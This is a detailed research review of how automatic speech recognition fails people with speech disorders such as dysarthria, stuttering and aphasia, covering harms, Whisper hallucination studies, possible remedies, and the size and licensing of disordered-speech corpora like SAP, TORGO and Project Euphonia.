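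The evidence on live captions comes from a study of only three people with ALS. *How People Living With Amyotrophic Lateral Sclerosis Use Personalized Automatic Speech Recognition* (Cave, 2024) followed them for up to 12 months as they used a Google app that adapts its captions to one person's speech. Depending on the person and the session, only 13–50% of the captions preserved the speaker's meaning.

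One of the three was a doctoral student who wanted to use the app in meetings with her university supervisor. She recorded technical terms to prepare it, but decided not to use it because she worried about how the supervisor would react to errors. Another, who led an IT team, sometimes used the captions with colleagues but typed on his phone when his exact words mattered. He had also stopped leading training sessions because his speech had become harder to understand. Studies of work need to separate losses caused by recognition errors from those caused by unclear speech, since better software might not reverse the second kind.

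*Cripping AI* (2026) lists automatic captions among the tools that often have great difficulty with the speech of people who stutter. Little research has measured how caption errors harm these speakers in meetings.

### Health care

The third person in Cave's study used a whiteboard instead of speech recognition when she spoke with her doctor, because she wanted the doctor to understand her exact words. Her case doesn't show that a recognition error harmed a patient. She was able to write by hand, which some patients can't do.

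Hussein (2026), in *Voice-first generative artificial intelligence in healthcare requires end-to-end patient-safety validation*, describes a hypothetical case in which a voice system that performs well on average misses a warning sign after surgery. The case concerns a Somali speaker without a speech disorder, but the same danger is plausible for dysarthric speech because a transcript with missing words, like some of GPT-4o's, can still read smoothly.

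A transcript that leaves out repetitions can also be unsuitable for clinical use. Toyin and colleagues surveyed 30 speech therapists, who generally preferred transcripts that kept repetitions, while people who stutter generally preferred transcripts of the words they meant to say.

### Phone menus, job interviews and emergencies

The outline for a 2025 workshop, *Speech AI for All*, lists automated phone menus and AI-run job interviews as risks to people with speech differences. Someone who can't get through a spoken menu may never reach their bank or clinic, and an interview system that works from a faulty transcript may judge a candidate on words they never said. The outline gives no figures, and how often either happens is unknown.

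Tests on relaxed speech could underestimate recognition errors in interviews. In Toyin and colleagues' survey, most people who stutter said their stuttering became much worse in formal or high-pressure situations.

The same concern applies in an emergency, such as when someone has fallen and wants to call for help by voice. The device must recognize both the wake word and the command, probably while the person is frightened or in pain. The survey answers about wake words suggest that recognition could fail, but published tests of emergency voice calls by people with speech disorders are hard to find.

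### When typing is not an option

Most of the workarounds so far require usable hands. All three people in Cave's study kept good fine motor control, so they could write or type when the captions failed. But dysarthria often occurs together with a physical disability, so someone who can't turn off an alarm by voice may not be able to press the button either.

The people who could benefit most from voice control often can't use it, which Alsayegh and Masood describe as a paradox. In the Speech Accessibility Project's *Participant Q&A*, two speech therapists at a care centre in Delaware describe residents who rely on voice technology for independence and get frustrated when it doesn't recognise their speech. When a device fails, a relative or carer may have to do the task instead. One man with dysarthria told Jaddoh and colleagues in an interview that a voice assistant would give his wife a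 break from looking things up for him.

Tremor can also make typing difficult. In the Parkinson's survey, 52 of the 166 users said the technology helped them with the disease, and 33 of those 52 mentioned turning speech into text.

For other people, the difficulty with screens is cognitive. *Interacting with Alexa* (Senette, 2026) describes a study of one Italian woman with Down syndrome who had given up on a tablet because its menus and icons were too hard to use. Over nine months with Alexa, she made several hundred requests in most months, mainly to play music and control the device. The share of commands she repeated after a failure fell from about 20% to below 10%. Alexa responded even when she called it "Alessa", but she kept having trouble with the command for notifications, a word she did not use in everyday life.

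She also took her medication after all 270 of Alexa's reminders, whereas her caregiver estimated that she had previously taken it about half the time. This result shows how much a voice device might add to one person's independence, but it doesn't measure the harm recognition errors cause, because spoken reminders don't depend on speech recognition.

### Longer listening and other remedies

A voice assistant that waits longer before it stops listening will cut fewer people off. Lea and colleagues tested three longer waiting times on 5,370 recorded commands from 41 people with moderate or severe stutters. They set those times using recordings from other people with mild, moderate or severe stutters.

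| Setting | Commands cut off | Median delay after the person finished |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 23.8% | 0.45 seconds |
| Set for mild stuttering | 4.9% | 1.67 seconds |
| Set for moderate stuttering | 2.5% | 2.19 seconds |
| Set for severe stuttering | 0.8% | 3.10 seconds |

The standard setting is designed to cut off only 3% of commands from the general population, but it cut off more than half of the commands from seven of the 41 people who stutter. The setting for mild stuttering prevented most of these cut-offs but added more than a second to the typical wait. Because the test used recordings, it does not show whether people would complete more tasks or find the delay annoying.

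One fixed delay is unlikely to suit everyone, or even the same person every day. In the survey, 40 of the 61 participants said their speech changed from day to day. CANAXESS's design guide *Accessible voice UX* recommends that systems adapt their listening time and let users override it. According to Bleakley and colleagues, Amazon had already added an option for Alexa to wait longer.

Some phones let the user hold down a button while speaking, so the software doesn't have to detect when a command is over. All 27 survey participants whose devices had this feature called it useful, and some said it made them feel less rushed. The feature only works for people who can hold down a button.

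CANAXESS also advises designers to let people correct a single word, choose between possible interpretations, or switch to typing without starting again. The guide does not test these ideas, but one participant in Bleakley and colleagues' study explained why correcting a single word might help. If someone asks where to buy chips and the device answers about sheep, they know which word to say more clearly.

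Another approach replaces spoken commands. Jaddoh and colleagues asked eight Arabic-speaking patients with dysarthria to control a device with ordinary Alexa commands, with simple sounds such as "aaa" for the lights, and with their eyes. On a usability scale from 0 to 100, the sounds scored 84.7, Alexa 79.1 and eye control 52.8. Eye control was also more physically demanding than the other two. The difference between the sounds and Alexa was not statistically significant, and the sound system had only five commands.

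These remedies help least when someone has severe dysarthria and can't use their hands. Waiting longer doesn't make slurred words easier to recognise, and the person can't press buttons or type. Simple sounds may be enough for a few household tasks, but they can't replace dictation or conversation, which need better recognition.

### Who would rather not speak, and how large is the harm?

Recognition errors do not fully explain the low use of voice technology. When asked to imagine an assistant that understood them accurately, 53 of the 61 people in Lea and colleagues' survey were at least somewhat interested, and eight were not. Some said typing would still be easier. Of the 59 who answered about barriers to using assistants, 13 said that speaking took too much physical effort and 22 did not want other people to hear them.

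Communication devices, which speak messages the user types or selects, also give people more control over their exact words, but they are slow. Cave puts them at around 8–20 words a minute, and *It's Complicated* (2026) points out that a conversation has often moved on before the user can reply.

Many disabled people like voice assistants. *Investigating the Accessibility of Voice Assistants With Impaired Users* cites an analysis of reviews by disabled users in which about 86% of comments were positive, although having to speak aloud and with precise timing caused difficulty. Some of Bleakley and colleagues' participants found talking to a device less stressful than talking to a person, and used it to practise difficult sounds. In the Parkinson's survey, 27 of the 108 users with speech changes said that the technology asked them to repeat themselves less often than it had at first. They may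 have been speaking more clearly, they may have learned which commands worked, or the software may have improved.

The scale of harm is unknown. The review *Voice‐Assisted Technology as a Potential Tool for Addressing Speech and Voice Concerns* found only five studies that met its criteria, including those by Duffy and Bleakley and their colleagues. Most of the surveys and interviews recruited volunteers through charities, clinics or social media. Such samples can miss people who gave up on voice technology years ago, and they can also attract people with strong complaints, so they could understate or overstate the harm. A reliable estimate would need a representative sample of people with speech disorders, including those who have never owned a voice assistant, and a count of the calls, applications and everyday tasks they could not complete.

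## Why do speech recognisers fail on disordered speech?

Disordered speech can cause errors at every stage of a recogniser. The software may stop recording during a pause or fail to detect a weak voice. The encoder was trained mostly on typical speech and processes distorted sounds poorly. The decoder tends to replace those sounds with likely words.

Recognisers may fail on disordered speech because they were trained on too few examples of it, or because the speech has lost the differences that distinguish one word from another. More recordings can fix only the first problem. Lack of data explains much of the accuracy gap, even for severely disordered speech, but nobody knows how much of the remaining error further training could remove.

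### Pauses and weak voices

A recogniser can cut a speaker off when they pause in the middle of a command. The Apple system that Lea and colleagues tested estimates how likely it is that the person has finished, using the length of the silence and whether the latest word is a likely last word. It stops listening once that estimate passes a fixed threshold.

Apple set that threshold for the general population. Among people who stutter, the system cut off more commands from those who blocked more often (a correlation of 0.64). Drawn-out sounds had no clear effect, presumably because the microphone still picks up a voice during them.

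Transcription services can make the same mistake. In *Addressing Auditing Pitfalls in Automatic Speech Recognition Technologies*, Mei, Choi and colleagues (2026) tested six services on interviews with people who have aphasia. Microsoft's default model stopped transcribing during the speakers' long pauses, so the researchers had to switch to a continuous mode.

The software may also not register a very weak voice as speech at all. For the Czech speaker with a tracheostomy, a standard speech detector could not reliably separate the voice from other sounds. *Personalized Automatic Speech Recognition for a Dysarthric and Tracheostomic Speaker* describes a small replacement detector, trained on 1,057 one-second clips, that tolerates pauses of up to two seconds. The encoder never receives words that the detector drops, so a better encoder would not recover them.

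### Unfamiliar sounds

The encoder has learned which patterns of sound usually go with which speech sounds, and dysarthria changes both those patterns and their timing. *Unsupervised Rhythm and Voice Conversion of Dysarthric to Healthy Speech for ASR* (2025) found that silences and vowel-like sounds tended to last longer in a TORGO speaker with dysarthria than in one without. The Czech speaker says only 25–30 words a minute. To imitate this, the developers had to slow typical speech to a quarter of its speed and insert short silences.

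Stuttering produces different errors. In Lea and colleagues' recordings, 81% of the recogniser's errors were added words and fewer than 2% were missing words. The recogniser often transcribed a repeated syllable as a separate word, so an attempt at "vocabulary" might come out as "vocab cab Cavaleri".

The encoder preserves some information about a speaker's disorder. Engert and colleagues used wav2vec 2.0's output to predict clinicians' ratings, and their predictions had a correlation of about 0.8 with the ratings for imprecise consonants and 0.7 with those for intelligibility. This doesn't mean that the encoder also preserves the intended word.

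People with dysarthria distort sounds in different ways, so a recogniser cannot rely on one set of corrections for all of them. In *Idiosyncratic Versus Normative Modeling of Atypical Speech Recognition*, Raja, Ganesan and colleagues (2025) adapted a small version of Whisper separately to each of TORGO's eight speakers with dysarthria, then tested every model on every speaker. Two of the men had identical scores on all eight parts of a clinical speech assessment, but each man's model was much less accurate on the other's speech. Their WERs were 43% and 38% with their own models, and rose to 75% and 68% when the researchers swapped the models.

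One person's speech also varies over time. In Lea and colleagues' survey, 34 of 61 people who stutter said their speech changed during the day. Raja and colleagues warn that a model adapted to one person may become less accurate as that person's speech changes, which is a particular concern in progressive diseases such as ALS.

### How a blurred consonant becomes a wrong sentence

English speakers close their lips for both /b/ and /p/. At the start of a word, the sounds differ mainly in when the vocal folds begin to vibrate, which is almost as soon as the lips open for /b/ and a few hundredths of a second later for /p/. If a speaker can't coordinate lips and larynx precisely, the timing may fall in between, and "the doctor gave me a bill" could be heard as "the doctor gave me a pill". *AP-GRPO* (2026), which describes a method for reconstructing disordered speech, lists /p/ and /b/ among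 the pairs that dysarthria commonly blurs, along with /t/ and /d/.

The decoder then has to choose between "bill" and "pill". The numbers below are invented and assume that "pill" is nine times as likely as "bill" after "the doctor gave me a". The combined odds are the odds from the sound multiplied by the odds from the context.

| How the speaker says /b/ | Odds from the sound (bill : pill) | Odds from the context | Combined odds | Output |
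|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly | 100 : 1 | 1 : 9 | about 11 : 1 | bill |
| Blurred | 2 : 1 | 1 : 9 | 1 : 4.5 | pill |
| Exactly like /p/ | 1 : 1 | 1 : 9 | 1 : 9 | pill |

A modern decoder calculates a single probability instead of multiplying two, but it makes the same trade-off. When the consonant is blurred, the sound still matches "bill" better than "pill", but not by enough to outweigh the context, so the decoder outputs "the doctor gave me a pill", which is fluent and plausible.

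The last two rows have the same output but different remedies. An encoder that had learned how this speaker says /b/ might raise the odds from 2 : 1 to 20 : 1, enough to get the word right. If the speaker says both consonants in exactly the same way, training on the audio cannot teach the recogniser to tell them apart.

### Invented text

In the "pill" example, the recogniser misheard a word. Recognisers can also produce text that matches nothing in the recording, which researchers call hallucination. *Out of the Box, into the Clinic?* (2025), a study of older Dutch adults, separates hallucination from mishearings, such as "this guy" for "the sky", and from looping, in which a recogniser keeps repeating words that someone said.

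Pauses can trigger hallucination because the decoder keeps predicting text until it predicts an end marker. When the audio contains only silence or faint noise, the decoder relies mostly on the words it has already produced and patterns it learned in training, so it may continue the text as a language model would.

*Careless Whisper* (Koenecke, Choi and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known study of this problem. The researchers took nearly 40 hours of interviews from AphasiaBank, a research archive, and cut them into 13,140 segments of roughly one sentence each. Of these, 5,335 came from people with aphasia and 7,805 from a comparison group without it. In April and May 2023, they ran the segments through OpenAI's Whisper service twice. Invented text tended to change from one run to the next, so they checked by hand the transcripts that differed between runs and were longer than what the person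 had said.

In one segment, the speaker said only "pick the bread and peanut butter". The two runs each added a sentence that read like the next step of a recipe, one about combining softened butter in a mixing bowl and the other about dipping sticks in egg wash.

The researchers confirmed hallucinations in 187 segments, or 1.4%. The rate was 1.7% for people with aphasia and 1.2% for the comparison group. The researchers judged 38% of the hallucinated transcripts harmful, for example because of added violence, made-up names or false health information. Some ended with "Thank you for watching!", which suggests that the model had learned from online videos. The method missed any hallucination that was the same in both runs, so the true rate was probably higher.

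In the aphasia recordings, 41% of the time contained no voice or only a very weak one, compared with 15% for the comparison group. But pauses alone were a poor predictor of hallucinations. Among people with aphasia, silence made up 42.4% of the segments with hallucinations and 40.6% of the others.

Mei and colleagues, who include the same researchers, found a larger difference between the groups in transcripts from October 2023. They confirmed 56 hallucinations in Whisper's output, 53 of them in transcripts of people with aphasia, who supplied about 70% of the segments. After the researchers allowed for pauses, background noise and other factors, the odds of a hallucination were still about 4.5 times as high for people with aphasia. Adding silence or making other small edits to a subset of the recordings produced more hallucinations for people with aphasia than for the comparison group (85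 against 65).

These rates come from software that is now three years old. When Koenecke and colleagues reran the 187 problem segments in December 2023, only 12 still produced hallucinations. *CrisperWhisper* (2024) reports that a modified Whisper produced no harmful hallucinations on the same recordings but got stuck in loops on ten of them.

Koenecke and colleagues tested the 187 segments on services from Google, Amazon, Microsoft and two smaller companies, found no hallucinations, and concluded that the problem was specific to OpenAI. That comparison favoured the other companies, because the researchers had chosen segments on which Whisper failed. Later evidence contradicts their conclusion, at least for openly available models. For *HALAS* (2026), Barański, Jasiński and colleagues had people check the output of seven recognisers, including NVIDIA's Canary and Parakeet, on recordings of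 companies' calls with investors. All seven hallucinated, on 21–44% of the clips. The researchers picked clips on which the recognisers disagreed, so these rates don't reflect everyday use. Many of the hallucinations were short phrases such as "thank you" and "okay".

Whisper large-v3 still often produces text for recordings that contain no speech. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) cites an earlier test in which the model did this for 40% of such recordings. On another set of recordings the rate was 87%, and Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026) cut it to 27% by adjusting the encoder's internal signals (*Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*).

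For dysarthric speech, Moure and colleagues counted outputs with more errors than the number of words spoken, a rough measure that also includes loops and commentary. Among the ten audio-language models they studied in detail, the rate of such outputs when the models had no clinical information ranged from 2.6% for Voxtral-Small to 27.9% for Audio Flamingo 3, mostly because of commentary. Nobody appears to have repeated the *Careless Whisper* test on the commercial systems of late 2026.

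### Can knowledge of language fill the gap?

People often use context to work out an unclear word, and a recogniser with a better language model might do the same. This can work for stuttering. Lea and colleagues adjusted Apple's decoder to give more weight to likely word sequences and to penalise added words, which cut the average WER for people with moderate or severe stutters from 25.4% to 12.4%. Most of the errors were spurious words, to which a language model can assign a low probability.

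Dysarthria more often leads to wrong words, though the evidence there is weaker. *Bridging ASR and LLMs for Dysarthric Speech Recognition* (Aboeitta, Sharshar and colleagues, 2025) compared recognisers with different decoders. HuBERT is an encoder similar to wav2vec 2.0, while BART and Vicuna are language models. The second column shows how each system transcribed "The hotel owner shrugged".

| System | Output | WER, trained and tested on TORGO | WER, trained on TORGO and tested on UA-Speech |
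|---|---|---|---|
| HuBERT with a simple output layer | "otl omner shrugg" | 50% | 156% |
| Whisper | "the hotel man" | 38% | 120% |
| HuBERT with BART | "The otel owner shrug" | 30% | 98% |
| Whisper's encoder with Vicuna | "The hotel owner shrugged" | 21% | 87% |

The simple output layer produced non-words that resembled the sounds, while Whisper produced real words that changed the meaning. Adding Vicuna corrected this sentence and almost halved the error rate on TORGO. But the language model had to suit the task, since HuBERT did worse with GPT-2 (55%) than with no language model.

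The results on UA-Speech also make it unclear where the improvement came from. The corpus consists of single words, so a language model has no sentence context to use. Vicuna still cut Whisper's error rate from 40% to 26% when the researchers trained and tested on UA-Speech. It may have learned which words the corpus contains, which would also help explain why even the best system failed when the researchers trained it on one corpus and tested it on the other.

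In a May 2026 study, Moure and colleagues added diagnoses and clinical ratings to prompts, but this brought no real improvement either. Some models began to repeat sounds or words in their transcripts when the prompt mentioned that the speaker did so.

To find out why, the researchers tested other prompts on the two models that had done no worse with another speaker's profile than with the correct one. Unrelated text of the same length as a clinical profile did almost as much harm, but plain transcription instructions of that length did much less. Neither the length of the prompt nor the accuracy of the clinical details was therefore the main problem.

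The models might never have learned to connect clinical descriptions of a speaker with sounds. Moure and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning Voxtral-Small and testing it on speakers who were not in the training data. Training on audio alone cut its word error rate (WER) from 13.9% to 6.7%. A version that also received clinical descriptions reached 6.6%, a difference that could be due to chance, and it did just as well when given the wrong person's description. A smaller model, Gemma-4-E2B, did better with the correct description, but by about 0.4 percentage points at most.

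The one apparent exception was the set of recordings on which the audio-only version of Voxtral-Small had a WER above 40%. On these, the version with descriptions did better by 11.7 points. Moure and colleagues take this as a sign that clinical context helps most with the hardest speech. However, they chose those recordings because the audio-only version had failed on them, so a second version that made different mistakes would probably do better on them even if the descriptions were useless.

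### Too little data, or too little information?

Training on disordered speech appears to help most where speech is most distorted, the opposite of what we would expect if lost information were the main problem. In *Fine-Tuning a Transducer for Impaired Speech*, Nguyen, Dinh and Phan (2026) fine-tuned NVIDIA's Parakeet on SAP recordings and tested it on new speakers saying new sentences, grouped by how many errors Whisper made on their speech. Fine-tuning removed 20% of the character errors in the mildest group and 41% in the most severe.

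Other results also suggest that recognisers fail to use available information. Moure and colleagues halved Voxtral-Small's errors by fine-tuning it with the encoder unchanged, so the encoder's output must already have contained the necessary information. This isn't true of every model, since Raja and colleagues got their best results with the small version of Whisper by retraining only the encoder.

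Speech that is too unclear for dictation may still be clear enough for a fixed list of commands, because choosing from a short list takes less information. *Latent Phrase Matching for Dysarthric Speech* (Lea, Yee and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that compares what a person says with their own earlier recordings of a set of phrases. It worked at every level of severity among 32 people with dysarthria, but became less accurate as the number of phrases grew. Picking one of 50 equally likely phrases takes about 5.6 bits of information, since 2 to the power of 5.6 is roughly 50. Picking one of 10,000 equally likely words takes about 13.3 bits. Dictation requires a choice like that for every word, although context makes some words much more likely than others.

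The errors that remain after training are harder to explain. In Nguyen and colleagues' most severe group, the character error rate (CER) fell from 51.9% to 30.6%, still a high rate. The model may have needed more examples of speech this severe, or the speakers' sounds may no longer have been distinct. At Google, Tobin and Tomanek (2021) trained personal models for 195 people in *Personalized Automatic Speech Recognition Trained on Small Disordered Speech Datasets* and set an accuracy target for controlling a home. 63% of the models reached it with 3–4 minutes of recordings, and 79% did with 18–20 minutes. More data helped, but the study can't show whether the remaining fifth needed still more or had reached a limit.

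Another check is to compare the recogniser with listeners who know the speaker and hear only the audio. The Czech speaker's personal model was trained on about 27 hours of that person's speech. On the 25 recordings that the speaker's assistants also transcribed, its CER was 56.5%, compared with an average of 71% for the assistants and 42% for the best of them. The audio therefore probably contained information that the model did not use, though the best assistant had also helped to prepare the recordings and knew what the speaker was likely to say. Family and experienced carers can understand the speaker in person, when they can read lips and ask questions, so some of the information they need is evidently not in the audio.

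People with speech disorders differ in how well their speech keeps words distinct. *DIY Customized Speech Recognition for a Person with Speech Disabilities* (2026) describes a researcher with a speech disorder who trained a model on recordings of his own European Portuguese. The model had a word error rate (WER) of 12.4% on sentences that were not in its training data. Most of the remaining errors swapped one sound for another, and a listener could work out the intended word from context. His speech clearly kept most of the distinctions between words.

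In a more direct test, one person would record pairs such as "bill" and "pill" many times in random order. If listeners who knew the speaker could tell the words apart from the audio but a personal model could not, the model would need better training. If the listeners also failed, and the model did no better than chance however many recordings it was trained on, the two words probably no longer sounded different in that person's speech.

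## Which recordings of disordered speech exist, and who may use them?

Dozens of collections of disordered speech exist, but most include fewer than a hundred speakers, and few are openly licensed. The largest that outside researchers can obtain comes from the Speech Accessibility Project (SAP), which shares 1,090 hours of English from about 1,130 people under a signed agreement. Google's Project Euphonia has recorded about 3,000 people, but only Google's researchers may use the audio. In most other languages, researchers can get recordings of a few dozen people at best.

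### The main corpora

*Overview of Automatic Speech Analysis and Technologies for Neurodegenerative Disorders* (Sheikh, Sahidullah and Kodrasi, 2025) lists 17 corpora of speech affected by illness. Anyone can download six without approval, five require an application or a signed agreement, and six are closed to outside researchers. *CANDOR* (Muller, Roberts and colleagues, 2026) lists 61 corpora. The table draws on both papers and on the web pages of the institutions that hold the recordings. Speaker numbers exclude healthy comparison groups. "Under" and "over" mark limits calculated from *CANDOR*'s totals for each language.

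| Corpus | Speakers | Hours | Language | Etiology | Task | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UA-Speech (2008) | 16 | 9.4 for 15 of them | English | Cerebral palsy | Single words | Academic and government laboratories, on request |
| COPAS (2009) | 75 with dysarthria | 2.1 | Dutch | Mixed | Reading, free speech | Agreement |
| TORGO (2012) | 8 | 8 or 23, with healthy speakers | English | Cerebral palsy, ALS | Words, sentences, picture descriptions | Free download for academic, non-profit use |
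| PC-GITA (2014) | 50 | Under 4 | Spanish | Parkinson's | Reading, free speech | Signed agreement |
| EasyCall (2021) | 31 | Under 13 | Italian | Parkinson's, Huntington's, ALS, nerve disease | Spoken commands | Download, non-commercial use |
| SAP (from 2023) | About 1,130 | 1,090 | English | Parkinson's, ALS, cerebral palsy, Down syndrome, stroke | Commands, sentences from novels, answers to questions | Signed agreement and proposal |
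| CDSD (2024) | 44 | Over 90 | Mandarin | Cerebral palsy | Short utterances | Signed academic licence |
| EWA-DB (2024) | 95 with Parkinson's | 14.7 | Slovak | Parkinson's; also dementia | Reading, free speech | Agreement |
| NeuroVoz (2024) | 54 | Under 4 | Spanish | Parkinson's | Reading, repeating, free speech | Open licence |
| VOC-ALS (2024) | 102, of whom 81 have dysarthria | 1,224 recordings, with healthy speakers | Italian | ALS | Long vowels, repeated syllables | Non-commercial research |
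| Project Euphonia (2025 figures) | About 3,000 | 1.5 million utterances | English and four others | Several, including ALS, Parkinson's and Down syndrome | Reading phrases | Google's researchers only |

A university laboratory could get most of these. A company that wants to build an English product would have to apply to SAP, because UA-Speech and TORGO exclude commercial work and Euphonia is closed.

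Some large corpora are of little use for speech recognition because the speakers say few or no words. VOC-ALS contains only vowels and syllables. The mPower study collected smartphone data from 1,087 people with Parkinson's disease, but its voice task was to hold a vowel. The Saarbrücken Voice Database contains recordings of 1,356 German patients with voice disorders, who said vowels and one short greeting.

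Papers disagree about how many speakers UA-Speech contains. Kim, Hasegawa-Johnson and colleagues described 19 in *Dysarthric speech database for universal access research* (2008), each of whom read 765 isolated words. Three have since withdrawn permission or had their data corrupted, according to the University of Illinois' *UASpeech*, and the university now distributes recordings of 16, the correct number for the current corpus. Many papers still give 15, including *Interpretable Deep Learning Model for the Detection and Reconstruction of Dysarthric Speech* (2019), which counts 11 men and four women, and *SpeechDx*, a benchmark from June 2026. The researchers may have left out one speaker or repeated an earlier paper's figure.

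The length of TORGO is uncertain too. *SpeechDx* gives about 8 hours, while TORGO's creators, Rudzicz, Hirst and colleagues (2012), give about 23 hours in *TORGO Database of Dysarthric Articulation*. Both figures include the seven healthy speakers. Two microphones recorded each speaker at the same time, according to the University of Toronto's *The TORGO Database*, so adding up the audio files may count the same speech twice, which could explain part of the difference.

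### The Speech Accessibility Project

Published counts of SAP speakers range from 211 to about 2,000, because some cover everyone the project has recorded and others cover a particular release.

| What the figure describes | People | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| First release, October 2023, Parkinson's disease only | 253 | – |
| Part of that release open to outside researchers from April 2024 | 211 | 175 |
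| Release of April 2024, used in the 2025 challenge | 524 | About 415 |
| Release used by Moure and colleagues, May 2026 | 959 | – |
| Copy held by Muller and colleagues, July 2026 | 1,236 | 868 |
| Package on the project's website | About 1,130 | 1,090 |
| Everyone who had submitted recordings by September 2025 | About 2,000 | – |

*Robust Cross-Etiology and Speaker-Independent Dysarthric Speech Recognition* (2025) gives the figures for the first release, and Zheng and colleagues give those for the 2025 challenge. The Speech Accessibility Project's *Conduct research through the project* gives the website's figures, and its *Coming together to expand voice recognition* gives the count of about 2,000. Muller and colleagues' copy has more people but fewer hours of audio than the package on the website. They may have a different release or have dropped some of the audio.

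The project has recorded roughly 870 people whose speech is not in the package on its website. Checking takes time because at least one person listens to every recording before release. The project also withholds some speakers' recordings for testing. In the first release, it reserved 42 of the 253 speakers for the test set and gave outside researchers recordings of the other 211.

Most of the speech in the early releases came from people with Parkinson's disease because the project recruited nobody else until November 2023. They supplied about three quarters of the recorded hours in the 2025 challenge, but now make up about a third of the speakers. Muller and colleagues' copy has 420 speakers with Parkinson's disease, 311 with ALS, 240 with cerebral palsy, 165 with Down syndrome and 97 who have had a stroke.

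The Speech Accessibility Project recruited slowly at first, partly because people did not know or trust it. In August 2025, it reported that nearly 15 partner organisations, such as cerebral palsy charities, had put it in touch with 4,500 potential participants, of whom nearly 2,000 enrolled. In May 2026, the project announced that for its next phase it was recruiting American adults who stutter, with the non-profit AImpower.org, and adults who are deaf or hard of hearing, with Gallaudet University.

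The Speech Accessibility Project (SAP) gives recordings directly to the five companies that fund it, according to its *Frequently asked questions*. Other companies, universities and non-profits apply with a signed data use agreement and a one-page proposal. Approval typically takes two to four weeks. The organisers of SAP's second challenge, in 2026, extended the deadline partly because some teams were still waiting for their agreements. About 65 organisations now use the data.

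The Speech Accessibility Project set out its main terms of use in April 2024, when it first shared data beyond its sponsors. Users may not share the recordings or try to identify a speaker, and they must delete the recordings of anyone who withdraws consent. They receive transcripts and, for some recordings, clinicians' ratings. The project releases speakers' age, gender and race only as totals, according to its *FAQ on using our data*.

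The agreement is less restrictive about trained recognisers. Muller and colleagues, who have signed it, report that it treats a model as a research result rather than data, provided the model contains no more than a trivial part of the recordings. Users may publish or sell such a model. A company can therefore sell a recogniser trained on SAP, but it can't publish the recordings for others to check its work.

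### Project Euphonia

Google's collection has more speakers than SAP. Martin, MacDonald and colleagues (2025) report in *Project Euphonia* that by February 2025 it had more than 1.5 million utterances from about 3,000 speakers. They say the corpus is proprietary and only Google's researchers have access to it. Muller and colleagues state that Google has never released the data.

Google has instead released an open-source version of its recording software, along with code and instructions for adapting a recogniser to one person. These tools save a new project some engineering work, but the project still has to find and record its own speakers.

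Most of Euphonia is in English. Martin and colleagues describe 132 speakers of other languages: 76 of Japanese, 38 of Spanish, 14 of French and four of Hindi. The numbers are uneven because the researchers recruited through patient organisations for a fixed period, without a target for each language. They had all 132 speakers read short scripted phrases because these are less tiring to record and much easier to transcribe, but a recogniser trained on them gets no examples of the pauses and restarts of ordinary conversation.

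### Why an "open-source" corpus may need a signature

*The Speech Accessibility Project* (2025), by Zwilling, Hasegawa-Johnson and colleagues, who include the project's leader, calls SAP an "open-source" database, but the project's *About the project* describes a "private, de-identified dataset". Open-source software has a licence that lets anyone use, alter and redistribute the code. SAP's terms forbid redistribution, so it does not meet that definition. Zwilling and colleagues appear to mean that researchers outside the project can apply for the data.

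Other papers use similar words just as loosely. *Innovative Speech-Based Deep Learning Approaches for Parkinson's Disease Classification* (2024) has a table of "publicly available" datasets, with a footnote about signing a user agreement before downloading. In *HUPA* (2026), Puerta-Acevedo, Alcalá-Durand and colleagues describe their collection of Spanish voice recordings as open-access, although users must accept a data use agreement and wait for approval.

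Puerta-Acevedo and colleagues base this usage on the FAIR principles, widely used guidelines under which data should be findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable. Because the principles allow a login or an approval step as long as the conditions are clear, the researchers count four arrangements as open access: direct download, download after registration, release of measurements without the audio, and release after approval or a signed agreement. This is a reasonable way to describe how researchers find and obtain data, but it gives little information about what they may then do with it.

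A corpus that is easy to download can have stricter terms of use than one that requires a signature. Sheikh and colleagues class TORGO and EasyCall as public because users can download them without signing anything, but the terms of both forbid commercial use. SAP requires a signature but allows companies to use it to train commercial products. None of the three has an open licence, meaning a licence that lets anyone use, alter and redistribute the data and requires at most that they credit the source and share altered versions on the same terms.

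Even recordings with an open licence may have limits on their use. Wiafe, Ekpezu and colleagues (2026), in *Enabling Automatic Disordered Speech Recognition*, describe 50 hours of recordings in Akan, a Ghanaian language. The corpus has an open licence, but Muller and colleagues found that its consent form limits use to training speech recognisers.

### How much of CANDOR is open?

Muller and colleagues, most of whom work for the Scott-Morgan Foundation in England or its laboratory, built CANDOR by obtaining corpora from their owners and converting them to one format. It covers 17 languages and includes 1,179 hours of speech from 2,057 speakers whom the team classifies as dysarthric. Thirty of its 61 corpora contain only healthy speakers, for comparison, so only the licence figures for the other 31 matter here.

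| Terms | Corpora | Dysarthric speakers | Hours of dysarthric speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open licence | 9 | 215 | 97.0 |
| Non-commercial use only | 2 | 62 | 23.6 |
| Non-commercial use, no sharing of altered versions | 1 | 7 | 0.4 |
| Agreement or research-only terms, no redistribution | 16 | 1,678 | 956.4 |
| Redistribution explicitly prohibited | 3 | 95 | 101.6 |

Open licences cover nine of the 31 corpora (29%) but only 97 of the 1,179 hours (8.2%). Most of that difference is due to SAP, which supplies 868 of the hours. Without SAP, the 97 open hours would make up 31.2% of the remaining 311. A developer who could not sign agreements would have only those 97 hours to use.

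About 70 of those 97 hours are in Akan, Ga, Swahili and Luganda, and the only openly licensed English comes from Kenya and Uganda. CANDOR has no openly licensed dysarthric speech in American or British English.

The percentages describe only CANDOR, which one team compiled from the recordings it could obtain, so they do not estimate how much of the world's clinical speech is open. CANDOR has just three French speakers, taken from public broadcasts, although Puerta-Acevedo and colleagues mention a closed French corpus of 990 patients with dysarthria, and Sheikh and colleagues list another with 138 patients. CANDOR also lacks Nemours, an American corpus of 11 men with dysarthria, and corpora in Korean and Cantonese.

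Open corpora hold 215 of CANDOR's 2,057 speakers, or 10.5%. Adding the 3,000 speakers in Euphonia, a closed collection, would lower the share to about 4%, though this comparison is rough because not everyone in Euphonia has dysarthria. CANDOR also leaves out some easily obtained recordings. It has no dysarthric Czech speech, although Sheikh and colleagues list a public Czech corpus of 61 people with Parkinson's disease or similar conditions.

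The count of 2,057 speakers is approximate because some corpora record only a diagnosis, and a person with Parkinson's disease may have no noticeable speech problem. In VOC-ALS, the only corpus where Muller and colleagues could check, 21 of the 102 people with ALS had no measurable speech impairment.

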